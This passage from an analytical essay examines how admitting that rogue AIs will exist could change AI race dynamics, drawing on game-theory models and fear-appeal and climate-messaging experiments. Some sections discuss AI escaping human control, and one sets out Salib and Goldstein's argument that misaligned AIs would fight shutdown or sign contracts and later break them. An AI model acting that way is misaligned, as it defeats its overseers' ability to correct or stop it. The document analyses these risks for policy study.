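A company or state with rivals has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of prevention and also guess what its rivals will do, because holding back may be worthwhile if they do the same but ruinous if they don't. A public concession that some rogue AIs will exist may change each developer's view of the danger and of how the others will react.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models of a race. In both, two developers decide at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race.

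In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both developers would prefer that neither raced. For example, each might get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Racing then brings a developer 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so both race and each gets 2.

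If a lone racer gets only 3, perhaps because hurried work is dangerous, the same situation becomes an assurance game:

| A developer's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. Each would gladly hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

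Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who want their own side to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most valuable work at least as well as people) in effect assume a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects that assumption, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It argues that a superintelligent AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Because the assumption behind the race also implies that racing is dangerous, rational, well-informed states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

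### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game, let q be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice if q is above 2/3, so a developer has to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

Critics worry that a developer will take the concession to mean that joint restraint will fail anyway. Suppose it fails with probability f, and failure leaves each side with 1 instead of 4. Joint restraint is then worth 4 − 3f, and the required confidence that the rival will hold back rises to 2/(3 − 3f). At f = 0.2, the developer has to be 83 per cent sure. Above f = 1/3, racing is better even if the developer is certain that its rival will hold back, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

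Defenders of the concession assume instead that rivals will conclude racing is more dangerous for whoever does it. If that conclusion lowers the value of racing by 1, the required confidence drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

One sentence can convey both that racing is worse than rivals thought and that joint restraint may fail. If the payoff from racing falls by c and joint restraint fails with chance f, the developer needs a confidence of (2 − c)/(3 − 3f) that its rival will hold back. With c = 1 and f = 0.2 this is 42 per cent, well below the original two-thirds. In general, the concession makes restraint easier if c is more than twice f, and harder if c is less than that. The theory does not determine which effect company heads or presidents would consider larger.

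The critics' version also depends on where the rogue AIs come from. If a criminal group builds them and they do the same harm to both developers whatever the developers do, every number in the table drops by the same amount, say 1, and the required confidence stays at two-thirds. In that case, "rogue AIs are coming anyway" is no reason to race. It becomes one only if a developer thinks the failure to prevent rogue AIs lowers the value of joint restraint more than the value of racing. A developer could plausibly think so, since joint restraint may have been worth 4 mainly because it was supposed to prevent them.

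In a prisoner's dilemma, neither developer holds back voluntarily, so a gloomy statement can't reduce voluntary restraint, though it could still persuade legislators that a treaty with penalties isn't worth signing. A frightening statement could even create some restraint. If the payoff from racing is 1.5 lower than developers thought, a lone racer gets 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. Each developer then needs only 50 per cent confidence that the other will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile.

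Fear of falling behind a rival can outweigh all of these effects, so an official can believe everything said about rogue AIs and still race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the assurance game, such fear makes the payoff for being left behind much lower than 0. If that payoff is −4, a developer needs to be 86 per cent confident that its rival will restrain itself before it does the same, and lowering the payoff for racing by 1 only reduces that threshold to 71 per cent.

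### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

With many developers, cooperation also depends on whether they have a definite target. Suppose ten companies can each join a safety scheme, at a cost of 1, to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 5. If everyone knows that the scheme works only when all ten take part, a company that expects the other nine to join will join too, because it pays 1 to avoid a certain loss of 5.

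Uncertainty about how many participants the scheme needs can create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each company that joins then lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 to that company, but joining costs it 1. Every company therefore stays out, even though all ten joining would halve the chance of disaster and save each company 2.5 for a cost of 1.

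The concession could weaken a company's reason to cooperate. A company may join a scheme that is meant to contain every AI if all companies take part. If it then hears that some AIs will escape regardless, it may see its own contribution as a small reduction in a large risk. People who make the concession can guard against this by proposing a target that companies can reach, such as requiring every developer to be able to find and shut down an escaped system within a day. Companies could tell whether they had met such a target, though whether it would be sufficient is a technical question.

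### A race that the firms can slow down

Real developers choose repeatedly, and can speed up, pause and watch each other. In September 2026, several company heads publicly favoured slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published the same month, models when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms each choose how fast to build capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety level, which represents progress in areas such as alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. A disaster can strike only if the more advanced firm's capability is above the safety level. It may then come at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink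 as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value as the real, changing risk does. They then look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety, is not.
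- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The firm would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is small, but it still makes racing the better choice for a firm that expects its rival to keep racing.

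The concession's effect in this model depends on what the firms take from it. If they conclude that running ahead of safety is more dangerous than they thought, the hazard goes up, and a big enough rise eliminates the racing equilibrium. This is the best theoretical support for candour. If firms care little enough about the distant future, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome when the hazard is low, so firms that wrongly believe the danger is small will race however well they can monitor each other.

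If the firms instead conclude that safety research is slow, g falls and pacing becomes harder. With a constant hazard of 0.3 and g = 0.9, the dividing lines are 0.1 and 0.2, so all-out racing isn't an equilibrium. If g falls to 0.5, the same hazard is too low to sustain permanent pacing.

The firms might also conclude that a disaster will come at some steady rate whatever they do. In the equations, a danger they can't influence has the same effect as impatience, because both make later profits count for less. Fudenberg and Koh prove that impatience never makes pacing easier and usually makes it harder. Fatalism can therefore encourage a race even if neither firm thinks the other has changed.

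Preparedness may weaken the case for prevention when a single government decides, but in the model, faster preparation makes pacing easier to sustain. Preparedness is part of the safety level, so preparing faster raises g. A firm that keeps to the safety level can then grow almost as quickly as one that races, and therefore gives up less by not racing. This works only if preparedness makes more advanced AI safe, which emergency plans that merely limit the harm after an escape would not do.

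The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model closes both companies forever, so it resembles a permanent loss of control far more than a breach or a brief escape. A company that expects to survive other people's rogue AIs, or even to sell protection against them, has less reason to slow down than the firms in the model. But those firms care only about their profits, and real executives who also care about the rest of humanity would find pacing easier to sustain.

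### What publicity adds

In an assurance game, it matters a great deal whether an expert with bad news about racing tells each developer privately or announces it at a press conference.

Suppose each developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Each would need to put that chance at two-thirds before holding back itself, so both race. Private briefings now convince each of them that the payoff from racing is 1 lower than they thought, which reduces the required confidence to one-third. Both still race, because neither has reason to raise its 30 per cent estimate of the other's restraint. If they hear the news at the same press conference, however, each knows that the other also has a new reason to hold back. Each then only has to raise its estimate from 30 to 34 per cent for both to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* accordingly treats mutual understanding of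 the danger, and not just understanding, as what states still have to achieve.

A public concession can also spread discouragement. An executive may reject the claim that joint restraint will fail, but race anyway because she suspects her rival believes it. Companies that hear the same statement may also interpret it differently. If one takes it to mean that racing is riskier, and the other takes it to mean that restraint is futile, the first would be wrong to count on the second to hold back. Vague wording is therefore more dangerous among rivals than it would be with a single listener.

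A rival may also disregard a promise of restraint, because even a developer that intends to race has reason to make one. In the table above, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains by persuading the rival to hold back. The rival may disregard vivid descriptions of the dangers of racing for the same reason.

A law can be more convincing than a public concession, because passing it takes effort and people can see whether courts enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) discusses the view that law's most important job may be to solve assurance games, by giving each side a public sign of what the other will do. The concession is only a statement, but it could help indirectly if it led to a law.

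### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which rivals do worse when they know more about each other.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than low safety does.

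A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
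| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But in the right-hand column, where there is less enmity and cutting corners counts for a lot in the race, the teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

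This result concerns information about who is ahead, though people sometimes cite it as a warning against openness about AI in general. The concession is about danger, and a small extension of the model shows what effect that could have. If the teams learn that a disaster would be bad enough to double the distance between it and success, a rival's success looks less awful by comparison, which effectively halves e. For two teams with μ = 1 that know nothing about anyone's capability, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. If they know everyone's capability, the chance falls from 67 to 42 per cent. In both cases, a shared fear of disaster makes the teams more careful without any agreement between them.

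Learning that even complete precautions sometimes fail does not change the precautions teams take. If a fifth of perfectly careful projects end in disaster anyway, a team's own success and a rival's success both lose a fifth of their value. In this model, then, saying how bad a rogue AI would be helps, but saying that some failures are unavoidable makes no difference.

When a company admits a danger, such as a breakout like those of July 2026, it often also shows competitors how capable its model is. A rival could respond by taking more care or by moving faster. An academic's general forecast reveals much less about who is ahead.

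Openness about capabilities can help firms keep to a slower pace, an advantage that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. In their model, teams race once for a single prize, so a team can use news about its rival only to adjust its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to what they see. If a firm can develop an AI model in secret for a long time before deploying it, it can build a big lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. When the risks are moderate, firms keep to the slower pace only if this secret period is short enough. Companies that might agree to slow down therefore have good reason to show each other their progress, while companies in an all-out race might be safer knowing less.

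### Whether anyone believes the warning

All of these arguments assume that developers and governments believe what they hear. In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling", his name for publicising alarming dangers in their own products while claiming they can't do anything about them. He was criticising an Anthropic report on how AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford warning in a slick report that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames, and claiming to be powerless as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist.

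He says that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop immediately and try to stop every other laboratory too. Otherwise, he says, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

In the assurance game, a company can sincerely prefer that everyone hold back, yet keep racing because it doubts that its rivals will hold back and 2 is better than 0. Such a company could warn the public every day without hypocrisy. If another carmaker's trucks catch fire, Ford's customers are safe, so Ford loses nothing in safety by stopping its own production. Unlike Ford, an AI company that stopped could still be hurt, along with everyone else, by a rogue AI that a competitor built.

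But a cynical company would also keep building while urging everyone else to be careful, because a racer does best when its rivals slow down. In this game, a company's warnings can be sincere, but outsiders have no way to tell whether they are.

One reply to Newport is that companies normally hide the dangers of their products, so people should believe them when they admit to one. A commenter on his essay cited fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business was dangerous and went to great lengths to conceal it. Another commenter answered that AI companies talk up the dangers of their products for the same reason oil companies hid theirs, to attract investment.

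People disagree about whether the admission is against the company's interest, and the answer greatly affects how strongly it suggests the company is sincere. Suppose people start out thinking a company is equally likely to believe in the danger or not, and a company that believes in it issues a warning 60 per cent of the time. If warnings harm the company, one that doesn't believe in the danger might issue a warning only 10 per cent of the time, and a warning should raise people's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50 to 86 per cent. If warnings are good advertising, a company that doesn't believe in the danger might issue one 50 per cent of the time, and confidence should rise only to 55 per cent.

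By this standard, the most general concessions by companies are the least credible. Saying "Some AIs will escape human control" does a company little harm, suggests that its technology is impressive, and spreads the blame across the industry. A specific admission, such as "Our own model broke into another organisation's computers", exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation and is much harder to explain as marketing. Newport's charge also doesn't apply to people like Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company's products to sell when they gave their warnings.

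Rivals, unlike the public, may be able to judge the technical claim for themselves. They are more likely to doubt the speaker's intentions. To convince them, a company would have to do something it would regret if it secretly planned to race, such as letting outside inspectors see its unreleased models or supporting strict rules that also bind it.

Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer companies, by explaining the benefits of their products and affirming that they don't intend to cause existential damage. He thinks they can build useful AI products without moving towards such harm. The warnings are needless if he is right, but if he is wrong, the industry's reassurances would leave companies believing that the risk is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms with that belief can't sustain pacing.

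### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when racing is dangerous. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players didn't know when it would end.

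The player who got further won 100 units of experimental money, or half of that in a tie. Players who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned. The risk of losing it grew with the share of unsafe choices they had made, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

To see what kind of game this is, assume nine rounds and players who make the same choice every time. The average payoffs are then:

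| Maximum risk | Both safe | Lone unsafe player | Both unsafe | Lone safe player | Confidence needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Never enough |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% |

This is an assurance game at both 60 and 90 per cent risk, but the higher risk should make safe play far easier, so the 90 per cent group would have been much more careful if people reasoned this way. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more safe play at the higher risk before they ran the experiment, but they found practically no difference between the two groups. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict how they played either.

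The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful than players who were behind, but this result was weaker and only just statistically significant in one of the two main analyses.

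This slightly weakens the case for the concession, because telling developers that racing is even more dangerous than they thought may do less than the theory predicts, and one company that visibly races may undo a lot of persuasion. But the players did not ignore danger altogether. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, differed more from the other two groups than those two did from each other, though the difference was not significant from the second round on. This would fit a pattern in which a warning matters most to people who think the risk is small and adds little for those who already think it is large.

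The finding about the rival's moves is tentative. The researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a rogue AI would harm people outside the company that built it and could also harm the company's rivals. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

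No experiment of this size can settle what states and companies would do. The players knew the exact maximum risk, while nobody knows the true risk from rogue AIs, and listeners may distrust the motives of those who announce it. The players also could not sign a treaty or call in inspectors. They were individuals who risked losing a small payment in a single session, whereas a company's board or a national security council argues for weeks, answers to shareholders or voters, and has a reputation to protect. Much higher stakes might make such people more careful than the players were, or more afraid of falling behind.

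### Making a deal with the AIs

If misaligned AIs are going to exist, they could be parties to an agreement as well as the reason for one. Salib and Goldstein argue that people and roughly human-level AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, since the owners will want to switch off a misaligned AI and the AI will want to stop them. In their example, mutual attack leaves each side with 1,000, peace gives each 3,000, and attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides can gain from trade. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than a successful attack, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that doing so would just require more deals. But if each deal counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless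 series is worth only 3,000, so the deals would have to come quickly or be larger. In a comment on the forum post *When the AI Dam Breaks*, Williawa objects that AIs weak enough to need the legal system are probably weak enough to control without it, and that much stronger ones can ignore it. Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but they expect a long period in which AIs are strong enough to be dangerous and still gain more from trade than from war. Their proposal depends on how long that period lasts, because an AI that expects to outgrow it soon could sign contracts now and break them later.

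## Experiments on warnings about other dangers

Game theory can show what a company or state should do once it has drawn a conclusion from the concession, but not which conclusion people will draw. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. They randomly assign people to read different messages about smoking, HIV, vaccines or the climate, then compare what the groups believe, intend and sometimes do.

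Most of these messages warn that something bad may happen unless people act. Hardly any say it will happen even if they do, so the results apply only by analogy to conceding that rogue AIs will exist. But a few come fairly close, including one that told people they could catch HIV even while using a condom.

### How fear leads to action or denial

A fear appeal is an attempt to persuade people by describing the harm they will face if they ignore the advice given. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French translation of *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), describes two judgements that people make, one after the other.

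People first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

Someone who answers yes to both questions tries to control the danger, perhaps by stopping smoking. Looking for more information also counts as controlling the danger, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. Someone who answers no to either question tries to control the fear instead, perhaps by denying the risk ("it won't happen to me"), refusing to think about it, or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

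In this model, the concession should hold people's attention by making rogue AIs seem more likely, but it also lowers response efficacy by implying that prevention won't fully work.

Allen and Witte treat motivation as threat multiplied by efficacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning raises the threat a person perceives from 2 to 8 out of 10. If her efficacy is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, her motivation rises by 5.4. If it is 0.1, her motivation rises by only 0.6. A warning is therefore almost useless when efficacy is low, but it backfires only if denial and avoidance outweigh the small gain in motivation.

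### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

People who run campaigns disagree about whether fear appeals work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have also produced conflicting results.

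Allen and Witte combined the results of more than 100 articles. Stronger fear appeals were correlated with both more of the recommended behaviour (0.15) and more defensive reactions such as denial (0.20), so a single warning can evidently produce both. Defensive people were less likely to follow the advice, and people were more defensive when the warning gave them little reason to believe that they could follow the advice or that it would work.

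But Allen and Witte did not find the significant interaction between threat and efficacy that multiplication would produce. They suggest that they may have had too few studies to detect one. When efficacy messages were weak, strong threats still persuaded people more than weak threats did. Even so, they advise campaigners that strong fear appeals work only alongside equally strong efficacy messages and may otherwise backfire. This is a sensible precaution given their figures on defensiveness, but they don't show a backfire in persuasion.

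Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, were more sceptical. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, report their main results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Across eight comparisons, fear appeals changed behaviour by d = 0.11, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Across six comparisons, strong fear appeals worked better, by d = 0.31, when self-efficacy and response efficacy were both high than when either was low. The review *Sixty years of fear appeal research* similarly concludes that information about coping, especially information that increases self-efficacy, promotes protective action more than threatening information does.

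The largest of these meta-analyses, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), is more favourable to fear appeals. It combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29. If scores are normally distributed, a random person who saw the stronger fear appeal would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message contained an efficacy statement and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals do less good without an efficacy statement, but found no circumstances in which they did harm.

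The researchers disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked at behaviour, which few studies measure, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change.

Allen and Witte point out that when a message leaves out efficacy, people fall back on their own experience and beliefs. Such a message therefore doesn't necessarily make them feel helpless. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably already knows there is a vaccine. Few people have comparable knowledge of how to stop a rogue AI, so leaving remedies out of a warning about one may do more harm than the average of 0.21 suggests.

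Tannenbaum and colleagues list separate results for studies that tested fear at both low and high efficacy. Wong and Cappella (2009) found that fear made almost no difference when efficacy was low (−0.01, among 277 people) but a large difference when it was high (0.81, among 278). Chu (1966) found effects of 0.36 at low efficacy and 1.71 at high, with more than 200 people in each comparison.

In Smalec and Klingle (2000), warnings appeared to backfire strongly when efficacy was low, with an effect of −0.60 compared with 1.40 when efficacy was high. But each comparison had only 22 people, so the negative result could easily be due to chance. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found the reverse, with fear working best when there was no efficacy message. These studies give good reason to add a workable remedy to a warning, but only weak reason to think that a warning without one makes people do less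 than no warning would.

### How much fear is enough

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the extra fear made practically no difference (−0.05, with a margin of about 0.29 either way). Similarly, the players in the race experiment took almost the same risks whether the maximum danger was 60 or 90 per cent.

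If the same holds for AI, saying that rogue AIs are certain rather than possible may do little more to persuade people who are already worried. The stronger wording could still matter to a treasury official who has to put a number on the risk, but these experiments mostly measured how ordinary people reacted to a leaflet or a film, not how people calculate risk.

Fear appeals also had a larger effect when they recommended a single act, such as vaccination (0.43), than when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercise (0.21). Supporting a particular bill is closer to a single act. Pacing AI development requires repeated action over years, and a frightening announcement by itself is probably a poor way to sustain that.

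### Telling people that the protection can fail

Bigsby and Albarracín come closest to testing the concession, because they separated messages that don't mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on the remedy, two kinds that earlier researchers had usually grouped together. Their meta-analysis covers 158 comparisons of a fear appeal with a weaker warning or no warning, with 19,736 people in all.

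| What the fear appeal told people | Effect on intentions and behaviour (d) | People |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 10,254 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 | 8,171 |
| It may fail or doesn't work | 0.23 | 1,311 |
| They are able to do it, or how to do it | 0.29 | 6,336 |
| Nothing about their ability to do it | 0.31 | 12,825 |
| It is difficult to do | 0.09 | 575 |

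The first three rows and the last three divide the same 19,736 people in two ways. Messages about remedies that may fail still led people to follow the advice more than a weaker warning or none did, which is encouraging for people who want to make the concession. With 1,311 people, a rough margin of error is about 0.11 either way, which is wider than the margin Bigsby and Albarracín report but still leaves the effect above zero.

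This result calls for some caution because messages that admitted failure may have differed from the others in many other ways. Each study randomly assigned people to messages, but the studies were not randomly assigned to topics. The category also combines "this won't protect you" with "this won't always protect you", and conceding that rogue AIs will exist implies only the second claim about prevention.

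Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) told some people that condoms prevent HIV infection and others that "even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected". Condoms are worth using even though, like almost any protection, they sometimes fail. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear increased people's intentions by 0.76 with the first (high-efficacy) message and reduced them by 0.19 with the second (low-efficacy) message.

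Critics of the concession would predict this pattern. But each comparison included only 30 people, so the margin of error is about 0.7 either way. The low-efficacy message might have done considerable harm or some good.

Telling people that the remedy is difficult may be worse than telling them that it is imperfect. The 0.09 effect in the last row could be zero. If this applies to AI, saying "containment will sometimes fail" is less discouraging than saying "nobody can get these companies to cooperate", but speakers often say both together. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from 575 people, and in Bigsby and Albarracín's fuller statistical model, messages about difficulty did not differ significantly from messages that didn't mention people's ability.

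Their results also fit poorly with the advice in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* to concentrate on self-efficacy. Assurances that the action works made fear appeals more effective, while assurances that people could do it made no difference. But Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied the two kinds of assurance independently and measured intentions or behaviour. That study was Wurtele and Maddux's, and its results were odd. It is therefore too early to tell AI researchers which kind to offer.

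The effect of fear appeals varied greatly by topic. It was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases or weight, but only 0.06 in the 11 comparisons about environmental or social problems. A person can avoid most of the harm from smoking by quitting, whatever other people do, but can't stop climate change alone. Rogue AI is much more like climate change in this respect, so the climate experiments are a better guide to it than the larger body of research on health.

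### Gloom about the climate

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group saw a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while the control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could volunteer for a tedious task of checking numbers. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

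The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention, and raised it even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group.

These people were sharing a practical tip, not just more gloom. The tip was that giving up meat and dairy for two out of three meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent. But sharing takes almost no effort, so a warning that spreads widely can look much more successful than it is. Hinton's forecasts about AIs escaping control may reach a huge audience without persuading anyone to back a law.

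The fall in tree planting fits the critics' fear of resignation, since people who have just read about an overwhelming problem may think a few trees are pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention that possibility, but they also suggest that people may have lost patience with the survey, because the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, they found that five others increased tree planting, although some negative effects remained. The experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to resignation rather than impatience.

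The loss of policy support is harder to explain by boredom, because it appeared only among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure people's prior belief and had to estimate it, so this finding is less secure. Average belief was also very high, at 85.7 out of 100, so relatively few people were in the group whose support fell. If belief in rogue AI is weaker or more uneven, more of the audience could be in that group.

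An intervention about the effectiveness of collective action increased support for climate policy among people with modest to high belief in climate change. This agrees with the health research on adding a remedy to a warning, and suggests that the remedy can be something people do together, which is the only kind most members of the public could offer against a rogue AI.

In *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave people either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of progress in cutting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic account felt less distress and were less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one.

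This doesn't contradict the findings on efficacy, which concern reassurance about the remedy rather than the threat. Hearing that carbon taxes cut emissions gives people a reason to support the tax, whereas hearing that emissions are coming under control gives them a reason to relax. An AI company that wants to avoid discouraging people should therefore explain what reduces the number of escapes rather than claim that escapes are nothing to worry about.

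Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) plan to survey 10,000 Americans in a registered trial, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, that could add to the evidence on pessimism. Some will read scientific projections of the damage from climate change, and others will read the same projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. People in the second group who expect a ruined world may learn that scientists expect the world to be richer despite the damage.

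The researchers predict that both messages will increase support for moderate measures, such as labelling and modest carbon taxes, but that the message with growth forecasts will reduce support for drastic measures, such as bans on fossil fuels. If they are right, extreme pessimism sustains support for drastic policies, and correcting it would weaken that support.

The trial is due to end in January 2027. Its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists it as "in development" and gives no results. The trial may miss small effects. With 2,000 people in a group, the researchers expect to detect differences as small as about 4.4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but the best intervention in the 63-country experiment raised policy support by only 2.6 per cent.

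### Whether a backup plan weakens prevention

None of the climate messages so far mentioned a backup plan. Other experiments have tested whether learning about one lowers support for cutting emissions, and they are the nearest thing to a test of moral hazard from AI preparedness. Cutting emissions corresponds to prevention, while adaptation, such as building sea walls, corresponds to preparedness. Two more drastic backups are carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight.

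A backup plan might make people relax because the danger now looks manageable, or it might alarm them more because experts are preparing for the worst.

*Does Learning about Climate Change Adaptation Change Support for Mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) found little sign that reading about adaptation made people less willing to support emission cuts. This is good news for AI preparedness, which, like flood defences, is meant to limit damage without promising to make the problem go away.

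*The Influence of Learning about Carbon Dioxide Removal (CDR) on Support for Mitigation Policies* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) found that people who read about certain kinds of carbon removal, including machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat. People who saw less of a threat were less supportive of cutting emissions. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect.

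The researchers inferred this indirect effect from two links, one from the message to perceived threat and one from perceived threat to policy support. Random assignment supports only the first link, because nobody was randomly assigned to feel less threatened. The finding is therefore suggestive.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, told some participants about a solar geoengineering proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. When participants could then spend money on offsetting emissions, those who knew about the proposal spent more, apparently because they found the backup plan itself frightening.

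The danger of moral hazard thus seems to depend on how attractive the backup plan is. Shutting down data centres and living off food reserves is unpleasant, so people who hear about it may well want more prevention. Bengio's proposal for safe defensive AIs that would counter rogue ones is more like machines that clean the air, because it is a technical fix that would let development continue. If moral hazard appears anywhere in AI policy, that is a likely place. This is an extrapolation from climate research, not an argument against the merits of Bengio's plan.

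These experiments can show whether support for prevention falls, but not whether it falls too far. The climate researchers also surveyed ordinary people, who don't control the policies they were asked about, so the results can't show how strongly an AI company would react to the promise of a government clean-up.

### Admitting that a vaccine has drawbacks

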